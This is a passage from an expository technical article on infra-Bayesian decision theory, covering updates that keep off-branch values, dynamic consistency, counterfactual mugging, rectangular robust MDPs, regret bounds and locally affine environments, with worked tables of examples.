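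Another remedy is to let the worst case also depend on the agent's dice rolls, as if Omega could read them. The score of a randomized policy is then the average of the scores of the deterministic policies it mixes, so no mixture beats the best of them, and the agent in counterfactual mugging pays every time. But the linear program no longer computes this score, and planning is again a search over deterministic policies. The linear program is better suited to an agent that is unsure which of a few predictor-free environments it is in. Larger sets of environments need other structure, such as a rectangular form in which the worst case can vary independently from state to state.

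## Updating that keeps the value of branches not taken

A linear program computes a policy for every history at once. An agent would save most of that work if it could wait for each observation and then compare only the available actions. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates in the usual way refuses to pay because it drops the heads branch from its calculation. The infra-Bayesian update rule keeps the value of that branch as a constant. The agent's later choices then agree with its original ranking of policies, but the agent must already know what it would do on the branches the observation ruled out.

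### What an update must keep

Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the rule with an example that has no predictor. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments:

- In the matching environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the reversing environment, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

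Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the matching environment and 0.75 in the reversing one, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 and 0.25 respectively, so it guarantees only 0.25. So before the toss, the agent prefers to always say "tails".

Now suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The calculation leaves out the tails branch. An agent that says "tails" on tails expects ½ · 1 = 0.5 from that branch in the matching environment and ½ · 0.5 = 0.25 in the reversing one. Adding these amounts restores the original preference:

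| Answer on heads | Matching environment | Reversing environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + ½ · 1 = 1 | 0.25 + ½ · 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + ½ · 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The general rule replaces each environment *e* in the hypothesis with three things when the agent reaches a history *h*:

- the weight λ, which is the probability of reaching *h* in *e*;
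- the environment *e*_*h*, which describes how *e* behaves from *h* on;
- the off-branch value *b* = Σ P(*h*′ | π, *e*) · *U*(*h*′), summed over all complete histories *h*′ that do not begin with *h*.

The agent then scores a continuation σ, a rule for acting from *h* on, by

min over *e* in *H* of [*b* + λ · EU(σ, *e*_*h*)].

If the hypothesis contains a single ordinary environment, *b* adds the same amount to every continuation and λ multiplies them all by the same factor. Neither changes the ranking, so the agent can ignore both, as ordinary Bayesian planning does. With several environments, *b* and λ can affect which one is the worst.

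Keeping the weights without the off-branch values would make the problem worse. Suppose one environment gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Without *b*, every utility in the second environment is multiplied by 0.01, so that environment is nearly always the worst case and determines the agent's choice, even though it fits the observation badly. If the other branches are worth 1 in both environments, their off-branch values are 0.5 and 0.99. The second environment then guarantees at least 0.99, and the first correctly becomes the worst case.

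### Counterfactual mugging after tails

With the Nirvana trick, counterfactual mugging has one environment for each prediction, and tails has probability ½ in both. The heads branch contributes ½ · 100 = 50 if Omega predicted paying and nothing if Omega predicted refusal.

| Omega's prediction | Weight | Off-branch value | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | ½ | 50 | 50 − ½ · 10 = 45 | 50 + ½ · ∞ = ∞ |
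| Refusal | ½ | 0 | 0 + ½ · ∞ = ∞ | 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 |
| Worst case | | | 45 | 0 |

After seeing tails, the agent compares only the two actions open to it, but it gets the same values as before the toss, 45 for paying and 0 for refusing. Without the off-branch values, paying would score −5 and the agent would refuse. The rule works equally well with the missing probability that *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses in place of an infinite reward. The off-branch losses are then 0 for paying and 5/11 for refusing, and the largest expected losses are again 0.5 and 10/11.

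In Parfit's hitchhiker, the weights determine the choice instead. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and takes it to town if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Appel assumes the driver is 99 percent accurate and sets utilities of 0 for death, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying. All off-branch values are 0 because the agent dies on the other branch. Once the agent is in town, the environment in which the driver predicted payment has weight 0.99, and the other has weight 0.01. With an infinite reward for contradictions, paying scores 0.99 · 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing scores 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005. An agent that ignored the weights would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and refuse.

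If a contradiction is worth only 1, the worst case for paying is a driver who wrongly predicted refusal, so paying scores 0.01 · 1 = 0.01. The agent still pays, but the margin falls from 0.391 to 0.005. Appel takes the narrow margin as a sign that the agent is not evaluating the problem properly, and warns that small changes to such problems can produce wrong decisions. The update rule can't correct this, because it reproduces whatever scores the hypothesis gave at the start.

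### The dynamic consistency theorem

Let π be any policy, σ any continuation after *h*, and π_σ the policy that follows σ after *h* and π everywhere else. Diffractor and Vanessa prove that σ scores higher than π's own continuation after the update if and only if π_σ scores higher than π before any observation. The same holds for lower and equal scores. The agent therefore never wants to prevent its later self from choosing freely at *h*.

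The proof is short because every complete history either begins with *h* or doesn't. Splitting the expected utility into these two parts gives, for each environment,

EU(π_σ, *e*) = *b* + λ · EU(σ, *e*_*h*).

An ordinary environment responds only to actions actually taken, so *b* and λ are the same for every σ the agent considers. Taking the minimum over *e* on both sides gives the original score of π_σ on the left and the updated score of σ on the right. The two scores are equal, so the rankings are the same.

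Diffractor and Vanessa also rescale the result so that scores again run from 0 to 1. They subtract what the agent would be guaranteed if everything after *h* were worth 0, then divide by how much that guarantee would rise if everything after *h* were worth 1 instead of 0. In the coin example, they would subtract 0.25 and divide by 0.5, which turns the scores of 0.5 and 0.25 into 0.5 and 0. The divisor plays the role of the observation's probability in Bayes' rule, and equals it when the hypothesis contains one environment. With several environments, the divisors need not sum to 1 across the possible observations.

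The theorem also covers acausal hypotheses, such as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who reacts to what the agent would do with a full box. Here *b* and λ can change with σ, so the agent has to work out the consequences on every branch for each continuation it considers. Updating then saves little computation compared with evaluating whole policies.

### A plan that passes every check

Counterfactual mugging is an easy test for the rule because the agent has no decision to make if the coin lands heads. In general, *b* depends on what the agent would do on the other branches, so the agent needs a plan for them before it can update. If that plan is bad, an agent that follows the rule can end up keeping it.

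Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent answers A or B. Omega predicts what the agent would have answered to the other result. It pays 10 if both answers are A, 1 if both are B, and 0 if they differ. The hypothesis has four environments, one for each predicted policy, and gives infinite reward if the agent's answer contradicts the prediction. The agent contradicts a wrong prediction with probability at least ½, so this problem is pseudocausal and the worst case for each policy is the correct prediction.

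Let the agent's plan be B for both results, and let the coin land heads. If Omega predicted A on tails, the agent would contradict it there and collect the infinite reward, so those environments are never the worst. Two environments remain:

| Prediction for heads | Prediction for tails | Weight | Off-branch value | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | ½ | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| B | B | ½ | ½ | ∞ | ½ + ½ · 1 = 1 |
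| Worst case | | | | 0 | 1 |

The agent answers B on heads, and the same calculation gives B on tails. This plan passes both checks and earns 1, while answering A both times would earn 10. Each update is correct, because changing one answer alone would lower the payment to 0. As in the coin example with 10 and 20 dollars, the agent must change both answers together to earn more, and only a comparison made before the toss covers both branches.

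With more situations, far more bad policies pass. Suppose Omega draws one of ten situations at random and pays 10 if the agent would answer A in all of them, 1 if it would answer B in all of them, and 0 otherwise. There are 1,024 policies. Changing one answer improves only the 20 policies that are one answer away from all A or all B. The other 1,004 pass every check, and 1,002 of them earn nothing.

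The theorem therefore provides a test for a plan the agent already has. With two actions and two observations, checking each history separately takes 31 comparisons at horizon 5 and 1,023 at horizon 10. Each comparison still has to cover every environment in the hypothesis, and a general policy-dependent problem requires 2^31 environments at horizon 5.

A stronger test allows σ to be any continuation, so all later actions can be revised together. With a horizon of 5, the agent has 15 histories left to plan for after the first observation, and 2^15 = 32,768 continuations to compare. Answering B twice passes this test too. Before the first observation, the test covers all 2^31 policies, which is exhaustive search.

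Passing the checks can also guarantee very little in the game built from a 3-SAT formula. Changing one answer repairs every unsatisfied clause that contains the variable and breaks the clauses that only this answer satisfied. If no single change helps, each change breaks at least as many clauses as it repairs. Summed over all variables, this counts each unsatisfied clause three times and each satisfied clause at most once, so the plan satisfies at least three quarters of the clauses. That guarantee is weaker than the 7/8 that random answers satisfy on average. The theorem applies to this NP-hard game, so dynamic consistency cannot make the search fast unless P equals NP.

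Once the agent has a good plan, the rule lets it carry out the plan with little computation if the list of *K* environments is short. The agent stores *K* weights and *K* off-branch values. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation and adds the value of the newly excluded branches to *b*. Updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both together. The agent can then discard its plan for the excluded branches, because the stored numbers contain all it still needs from them.

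Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy acknowledge that knowing one's whole policy on other branches is a theoretical standard that real agents do not meet. Kosoy has also said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule.

### Plan-dependent updating in economics

Economists met the same difficulty in the study of ambiguity, where a decision-maker does not know the probabilities. Consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The agent then bets on red or black and receives 1 if it is right. The best bet depends on what a yellow ball would have paid:

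| Payment for a yellow ball | Guaranteed by planning to bet on red | Guaranteed by planning to bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent should plan to bet on red in the first case and on black in the second, even though the choice and payments after the announcement are the same in both. If it updates each possible urn separately, it bets on red in both cases, because red has at least a 1/3 chance of winning and black may have none. The infra-Bayesian rule follows the plan in both cases. If the urn has *k* black balls and yellow pays 1, the off-branch value is (60 − *k*)/90. Betting on black adds *k*/90, so the total is 2/3 for every urn.

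*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines updates that specify what the decision-maker would have received if the event had not occurred. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with a rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, expressed as preferences between actions. She considers the main novelty of her work with Appel to be combining this kind of uncertainty with reinforcement learning theory. Under one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules, the agent assumes the best outcome on every excluded branch. For sets of probability distributions like those in the urn example, this is equivalent to keeping only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. The agent then assumes there are 60 black balls and bets on black, even if a yellow ball would have paid nothing.

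*Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) makes the update depend on the plan. Its rules apply Bayes' rule to a subset of the original probability distributions, chosen according to the event, the available options and the option the decision-maker chose in advance. In the urn with a payment of 1 for yellow, keeping only the compositions with at least 30 black balls would preserve the choice of black, because black then has a probability of at least 1/2 after the announcement, while red is guaranteed only 1/3. The infra-Bayesian rule instead keeps every environment and adds a constant to each. Both approaches need a plan as input, so neither removes the work of finding one.

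Both also give up what economists call consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on outcomes that are still possible. One reader of the infra-Bayesian work asked why an agent that has seen the coin should defer to its earlier preferences. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, since the prior is subjective too. She added that guarantees for learning algorithms compare results from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. She makes an exception when the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own. For example, an agent that learns from running computations may reasonably change its beliefs about the outside world in ways the usual update would not allow.

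### Estimating the off-branch value

Appel observes that the rule uses the plan for other branches only to calculate λ and *b*. He suggests that an agent with a reasonable estimate of *b* might not need the plan itself. For example, people can learn that keeping secrets tends to benefit them, even when revealing one looks useful, without working out every situation in which a reputation for keeping them helps. Appel calls expected utility a "complexity shield" for this reason, and argues that it reduces how much the agent must store.

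Counterfactual mugging shows which errors in the estimate matter. The agent must estimate the value of heads if Omega predicted paying and its value if Omega predicted refusal. The correct values are 50 and 0. With an infinite reward for contradictions, the agent pays if the first estimate exceeds the second by more than 5.

| Estimate if Omega predicted paying | Estimate if Omega predicted refusal | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Decision |
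|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 45 | 0 | Pay |
| 30 | 20 | 25 | 20 | Pay |
| 1,050 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 1,000 | Pay |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 25 | Refuse |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | Refuse |

The decision is correct as long as each estimate is off by less than 22.5, and adding the same error to both doesn't change it. But an agent that uses a single estimate for both environments always refuses, even if that estimate is 50, exactly what the heads branch is worth to an agent that pays. The agent has to know how the value of heads varies with Omega's prediction, not just how well things generally go on other branches.

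The agent can tolerate less error when the options are closer in expected utility. If the coin lands heads only one time in ten, the off-branch values are 10 and 0 and paying loses 0.9 · 10 = 9, so an error of slightly more than 1 in the difference reverses the decision. That mistake lowers expected utility by only 1. More generally, if every estimate of *b* is within δ of the correct value, the score of each continuation is also within δ, and the agent loses at most 2δ by choosing the one with the highest estimated score.

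These losses can add up across histories. An agent at horizon 10 that revises its plan once at each of 1,023 histories could lose up to 2,046δ in total. To be sure of losing less than 1, it would need estimates accurate to within about 0.0005.

Rough estimates can also help an agent avoid a bad plan. In the game that pays 10 for two A answers and 1 for two B answers, suppose the agent has no plan for tails but thinks it would answer A with probability *p*. On heads, A is worth 10*p* and B is worth 1 − *p*, so the agent answers A if *p* exceeds 1/11. An agent that starts with an estimate of *p* = ½ for each coin result answers A both times and earns 10.

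This success depends on the payments. Suppose answering A on heads and B on tails costs 20, while the other payments stay the same. With *p* = ½, answering A on heads is worth ½ · 10 − ½ · 20 = −5 and answering B is worth 0.5, so the agent answers B. On tails, A is worth 5 and B is worth −9.5, so it answers A. The agent earns 0 for this pair of answers, even though each has the higher estimated value.

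## Planning state by state when the uncertainty splits by state

The infra-Bayesian update needs off-branch values because the worst case is a single environment chosen for all branches together. If the worst case could be chosen separately for each state, the agent could ignore the other branches and use backward induction again. Operations researchers have studied planning under this assumption since the 1970s, and it makes worst-case planning almost as fast as ordinary planning. The assumption fails when the environment contains a predictor, and an agent that makes it anyway in counterfactual mugging refuses to pay.

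### Rectangular sets

A Markov decision process (MDP) works like a POMDP, except that the agent can see the current state. The agent receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) when it takes action *a* in state *s* and moves to state *s*′. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only a set that contains the transition probabilities, and it maximizes its expected reward under the worst member of that set. A supra-MDP, the infra-Bayesian version, assigns each state-action pair a closed, convex set *T*(*s*, *a*) of probability distributions over next states.

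Each member of an uncertainty set specifies the transitions out of every state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a simple test for whether a set is rectangular: combining one member's transitions at some states with another's at the remaining states must always produce a member of the set. The name comes from rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, where every allowed value of *x* can be paired with every allowed value of *y*. The diagonal of such a rectangle covers the same values, but each *x* on it is paired with only one *y*.

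In a supra-MDP, the worst case can also differ between actions at the same state. This model in its current form comes from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named a weaker condition that lets the worst case differ only between states.

### The worst-case recursion

When an agent following a fixed policy is about to leave state *s*, its expected reward from then on is an average over next states, weighted by their probabilities. Since no weight is negative, the average is lowest when the value of every next state is as low as possible. A single environment in a rectangular set can give all these states their lowest values at once, because the transitions at one state don't restrict those at another. The minimum over whole environments can therefore be found by minimizing separately at each state.

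The same reasoning applies to the agent's choices. Raising the guaranteed value of a next state never lowers the guaranteed value of *s*, so the agent can choose the best action at each state separately. With *V*_*t*(*s*) for the guaranteed value of state *s* at step *t*, and a value of 0 after the last step, this gives

*V*_*t*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over θ in *T*(*s*, *a*) of Σ θ(*s*′) · [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *V*_(*t*+1)(*s*′)], summed over next states *s*′.

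The fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses this recursion, written with losses, to plan in supra-MDPs with a finite horizon. Gelb's example of a supra-MDP is a conservation group that knows each year whether a tiger population still exists. If the group manages the population, the chance of extinction in the next year is 0.06. If it does nothing, the chance is somewhere between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well the remaining tigers are connected. Suppose that each year that ends with living tigers is worth 10 and that managing them costs 2. The group works backwards from the final year, taking 0.2 as the worst case for doing nothing:

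| Years left | Manage | Do nothing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 · 10 − 2 = 7.4 | 0.8 · 10 = 8 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 0.94 · (10 + 8) − 2 = 14.92 | 0.8 · (10 + 8) = 14.4 | Manage |
| 3 | 0.94 · (10 + 14.92) − 2 = 21.42 | 0.8 · (10 + 14.92) = 19.94 | Manage |

Over three years there are 7 histories and 128 policies, but the recursion evaluates only two actions in each of two states at each of three steps, or 12 cases.

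In general the recursion solves *n* · |*S*| · |*A*| small minimization problems, where *n* is the horizon, *S* the set of states and *A* the set of actions, so it is efficient only if each problem is easy to solve. If every *T*(*s*, *a*) is a polytope with at most *m* corners, the minimum lies at a corner, and the calculation takes about *n* · |*S*|² · |*A*| · *m* multiplications. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and 5 corners, that is 5 billion multiplications, or about 5 seconds at a billion per second. Doubling the horizon doubles the time if the number of states stays the same.

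If the process never ends and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the agent can start from any guess and apply the recursion repeatedly. Grand-Clément shows that each pass multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it by at least a factor of 100. The resulting policy needs no memory of past states, and in a supra-MDP it also needs no randomization.

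Under the weaker condition, the agent may have to randomize. Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability *p*, the other action leads there with probability 1 − *p*, and an adversary sets *p* before the agent draws its action. Neither action alone guarantees any chance of reaching the good state, but choosing each half the time guarantees a probability of ½. The agent must then solve a small game at every state instead of just comparing actions.

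### Nature as an opponent

A robust MDP is equivalent to a game between the agent and an opponent who wants the agent to earn as little as possible. Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this kind, called stochastic games, in 1953. In Grand-Clément's version for sets that split by state and action, the agent sees the state *s* and picks an action *a*. The opponent then sees both and picks a distribution over next states from *T*(*s*, *a*).

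The opponent in a stochastic game may use the full history of play to change its behaviour from one visit to a state to the next, whereas the transition probabilities in a robust MDP usually stay fixed. With discounted rewards, this difference doesn't affect the outcome, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Results about stochastic games therefore often carry over to robust MDPs.

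The comparison also shows that the recursion can handle an opponent whose move depends on the current state and the action just taken, but not on what the agent would have done elsewhere. Omega, by contrast, makes one prediction for both branches.

### Updating without off-branch values

In a rectangular set, an agent can update each environment separately and still follow its original plan. The infra-Bayesian rule scores a continuation σ after history *h* by the minimum of *b* + λ · EU(σ, *e*_*h*), where *b* is the off-branch value and λ the probability of reaching *h*. Both *b* and λ depend only on what happens outside the part of the tree that follows *h*. If the set is rectangular over histories, any possible pair of *b* and λ can occur with any possible *e*_*h*, so the score is

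min over *b* and λ of [*b* + λ · *m*(σ)], where *m*(σ) is the minimum of EU(σ, *e*_*h*).

A continuation with a higher *m*(σ) never has a lower score, so the agent can compare continuations by *m*(σ) alone and ignore the other branches. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed the connection between rectangular sets of priors and dynamic consistency in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003).

An agent can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this can weaken what it can guarantee. For example, suppose a yellow ball pays 1 in the urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow. Let *m* be the probability that the ball is not yellow, and *r* the probability that it is red given that it is not yellow. Each can range from 1/3 to 1, but their product is always 1/3 because a third of the balls are red. A bet on black pays 1 unless the ball is red, so it is worth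 1 − *m* · *r*, which is 2/3 for every mix of black and yellow balls.

The smallest rectangular set containing these urns drops the condition on the product. It allows *m* = *r* = 1, an urn with 90 red balls, which the agent knows is impossible. Over this larger set, betting on black guarantees 0 and betting on red guarantees 1/3. The agent prefers red both before and after the announcement, so it is dynamically consistent, but it has given up a bet on black that was certain to be worth 2/3.

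### Links between states

The same loss can occur whenever two states share an unknown quantity. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a fair coin determines which of two states the agent starts in, and the payoffs in both depend on an unknown number *p* between 0 and 1. In the first state, the agent receives 1 − *p*. In the second, it can decline a bet and receive 0, or accept the bet and receive an expected 2*p* − 1.

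An agent that considers only the second state declines, because *p* might be 0. Before the toss, however, the bet works as insurance: it pays well when *p* is high, which is when the first state pays badly. Accepting half the time guarantees

½ · (1 − *p*) + ½ · ½ · (2*p* − 1) = ¼

for every *p*, while always declining guarantees 0. The agent's best behaviour in the second state thus depends on whether it might have started in the first. This resembles counterfactual mugging, although nothing here predicts the agent.

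Uncertainty can also be linked across time. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that without rectangularity, the best policy may have to depend on the whole history. Suppose one of two buttons always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always leads to nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It presses a button, collects any reward at the next step, and then returns to choose again. With γ = 0.9, a policy without memory can guarantee at most 2.37, by choosing at random each time. An agent that chooses at random once and then remembers which button works guarantees 4.29.

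For convex uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément shows that the recursion gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the worst case splits by state. The recursion takes a separate minimum at each state, so it gives the same result for a set as for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The minimum over the larger set cannot be higher, so the result is still a valid guarantee, but the agent may be able to guarantee much more.

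Computing the correct value can be hard even if the agent has nothing to decide. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues about a process that moves between *N* states along one-way links. The agent earns 1 each time the process is in its starting state. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities for which the probabilities of moving into each state from all states sum to 1. This condition connects the probabilities at different states and ensures that the average time between visits to the starting state is at most *N* steps.

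With discounting, the agent does worst when it returns to the start after exactly *N* steps every time, which gives a total reward of 1/(1 − γ^*N*). That can happen only if some route along the links visits every point once before returning to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete, so evaluating this one policy is NP-hard. In the game built from a 3-SAT formula, by contrast, evaluating a policy is easy and only finding the best one is hard.

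Some linked sets are easier to handle. If the set is a short list of environments, a linear program can find the best randomized policy. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total size of the errors in the transition probabilities, so a large error at one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Each way of dividing the total among states and actions gives a rectangular set, and these sets together make up the linked set. Kumar and colleagues use this structure to evaluate policies much faster than brute force. Sets built from a predictor generally lack it, because they contain a separate environment for each predicted policy instead of all small deviations from one estimate.

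*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) considers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. For these agents too, this type of recursion usually fails without rectangularity, and a policy that depends only on the current state may not be optimal.

### Counterfactual mugging with the link removed

The two environments that the Nirvana trick gives for counterfactual mugging, one for each prediction, do not form a rectangular set. Combining the heads branch of one environment with the tails branch of the other gives an environment in which Omega acts on different predictions on the two branches. A rectangular set must include both such combinations:

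| Prediction on heads | Prediction on tails | Pay on tails | Refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Paying | 45 | ∞ |
| Refusal | Refusal | ∞ | 0 |
| Refusal | Paying | −5 | ∞ |
| Paying | Refusal | ∞ | 50 |
| Worst of the first two | | 45 | 0 |
| Worst of all four | | −5 | 0 |

The third environment changes the decision. In it, Omega withholds the 100 on heads because it predicted refusal, but the agent can lose 10 on tails because Omega predicted paying. Paying is then worth ½ · 0 − ½ · 10 = −5, so the agent refuses. Backward induction gives the same result without listing the environments. It assigns heads its worst-case value of 0 and compares −10 with 0 on tails.

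In return, the agent can plan faster. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how to shrink a large MDP by merging several states into one, whose set of transitions includes those of all the original states. Any guarantee for the smaller process also holds for the larger one. In Gelb's model of a predictor, each state contains a predicted policy and a history, and the method can merge all states that share a history. At horizon 5, this reduces about 67 billion states to 31. In counterfactual mugging, it produces the four environments in the table. The guarantee of 0 is still true, because an agent that refuses does get 0, but the agent could have earned 45.

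This change preserves the effect of some predictors, because a rectangular set leaves links within a state intact. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent still takes one box, because the prediction affects the outcome only at the state where the agent acts.

State-by-state planning with a rectangular set fails in Parfit's hitchhiker, even though the rescue and the payment lie on the same path. With a driver who is 99 percent accurate, the set lets the worst case combine one prediction in the desert with a different one in town, so the lowest chance of rescue is 0.01 whatever the agent plans to do in town. Paying is then worth 0.01 · 0.4 = 0.004 and refusing is worth 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005, so the agent refuses. The actual driver foresees this and usually leaves the agent in the desert. The agent's expected utility is therefore 0.005, compared with 0.396 for an agent that pays.

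Keeping the prediction in the state restores the link, but the agent can't see that part of the state, so the recursion no longer applies. Hidden states make the model much more general. Gelb shows that a supra-POMDP can represent any hypothesis made up of a set of ordinary environments by having the state record which environment the agent is in and what has happened so far. Supra-POMDPs therefore include the NP-hard planning problems that the Nirvana trick produces.

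### Trials and computing time

An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true must learn as well as plan. Theorems about learning usually bound its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. For infra-Bayesian agents, the standard of comparison is the best guaranteed reward. If *v* is the highest reward per episode that any policy can guarantee under the true hypothesis, the regret after *T* episodes is

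*T* · *v* − (expected total reward).

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove a bound for robust MDPs with visible states and episodes of fixed length. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

*H* · √(*S*³ · *A* · *T*),

where *H* is the length of an episode, and *S* and *A* here stand for the numbers of states and actions. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. With 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, it falls below 1 after about 200,000 episodes if the omitted factors are ignored. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues, *H*² · (*S* · *A* · *T*²)^(1/3), would require about 20 million.

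These bounds count episodes, not the time the agent spends computing between them. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has the better bound, but they state that it is not computationally efficient, while Tian and colleagues' algorithm is. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √*T* in this setting is an open question. Such an algorithm exists for agents that can see their opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural for an agent learning about the world.

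Planning in a known robust MDP of this kind is fast, so the difficulty comes from learning. Ordinary Bayesian agents face a similar difficulty. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that finding the policy with the lowest average regret under a prior is usually intractable, although well-known algorithms achieve low regret. The post also calls the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak".

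Appel and Kosoy's general framework, which isn't limited to visible states, treats a whole policy for one episode as a single decision. A hypothesis assigns a set of possible outcome distributions to each decision. A predictor fits the framework directly, without the Nirvana trick, if it responds to the policy the agent has chosen for the current episode. Counterfactual mugging becomes a choice between paying, which is worth 45 on average, and refusing, which is worth 0. After 100 rounds of paying, the standard error of the average reward is about 5.5, small enough to show that paying is better.

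With longer episodes, there are as many decisions as policies, and if only one policy earns reward, the agent may have to try nearly all of them. The agent can need fewer trials when its hypotheses have more structure, because the result of one policy then gives information about others. The bound for such a class of hypotheses depends on its decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how much reward the agent must risk while several hypotheses still fit its observations. To achieve the bound, the agent draws each decision from a probability distribution that it recalculates every round. Written out in full, this distribution has one entry per policy, or 2^31 entries at horizon 5, even if the agent needs few episodes.

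## Environments where each action has its own separate effect

Planning with predictors is hard because the effect of one action can depend on what the agent would do at other histories. It would be easier if each action's effect did not depend on the rest of the policy. In *UDT1.01* (2024), Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, restricts environments in roughly this way. He wants an algorithm close to UDT1.0, which chooses only the current action, and he accepts a good policy instead of the best one.

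Appel takes the idea of restricting the class of environments from learning theory. No method can learn an arbitrary yes-or-no property of *n*-bit strings without seeing most of the 2^*n* answers, so learning theorists study restricted classes of properties. An agent that allows for every policy-dependent environment faces a much larger table of answers, and Appel blames this for a decade of slow progress on updateless decision theory.

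### Local affineness

The agent may now randomize, so a policy gives a probability for each action at each history. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, both numbered 0 and 1, and let π(*h*′) be the probability of taking action 1 at history *h*′. An environment is locally affine if, for every history *h*, the probability that the next observation is 1 has the form

*c*_*h* + Σ *m*_*h*(*h*′) · π(*h*′), summed over all histories *h*′ at which the agent acts.

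The number *m*_*h*(*h*′) is how much switching from action 0 to action 1 at *h*′ affects what follows *h*. This effect is the same whatever the agent does elsewhere. The constant *c*_*h* is the probability for an agent that always takes action 0.

The environment is strongly locally affine if this formula gives a number between 0 and 1 for every policy. Under the weaker condition, the formula can give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1 for some policies, as long as the values for all observations sum to 1.

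Counterfactual mugging meets the strong condition. If the agent pays on tails with probability *p*, and Omega consults a copy that randomizes independently, the agent receives the 100 on heads with probability *p*. Its expected utility is again 45*p*, which is affine in *p*. If Omega is right only with probability *q*, the probability of the reward on heads is (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*, so the effect of paying on this probability falls from 1 to 2*q* − 1. Paying is worthwhile if this effect exceeds 0.1, the ratio of the payment to the reward, so the threshold is again *q* = 0.55.

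Ordinary environments also meet the strong condition if the observations record the agent's past actions. The next observation then depends only on the history and the action the agent takes there.

Other environments have a locally affine approximation near any given policy, provided that small changes to the policy have smooth effects. The approximation starts from the default policy and adds the effect of each small change separately, as a tangent line approximates a curve. Take Dai's two copies, who receive money only if they choose different options. If they choose A with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they are paid with probability

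*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁).

This contains the product *p*₁*p*₂, so it isn't affine. Near the policy where copy 1 always chooses A and copy 2 always chooses B, the approximation is *p*₁ − *p*₂. For *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, it gives 0.8, close to the true 0.82. For the opposite policy, with *p*₁ = 0 and *p*₂ = 1, it gives −1, although the copies would certainly receive the money. The approximation is locally affine only in the weak sense and is reliable only near the default policy.

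### How much the restriction saves

Appel gives approximate counts of the numbers an agent needs to describe its environment:

- A general policy-dependent environment takes about |*O*|^(*n*+1) · |*A*|^(|*O*|^*n*) numbers.
- A locally affine environment takes about |*A*| · |*O*|^(2*n*+1), because it needs only the effect of each action at each history on what follows every other history.
- An agent that tracks only how its actions affect its present expected utility needs about |*A*| · |*O*|^*n*.

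For two actions and two observations, the counts are:

| Horizon | General | Locally affine | Effects on expected utility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 10 | 3.7 × 10^311 | 4.2 million | 2,048 |
| 20 | about 10^315,659 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 2.1 million |

These formulas round up. At horizon 5, a locally affine environment has 31 histories, each with 31 effects and one constant, so 992 numbers are enough to specify it. The difference is negligible compared with the reduction from double-exponential to exponential growth.

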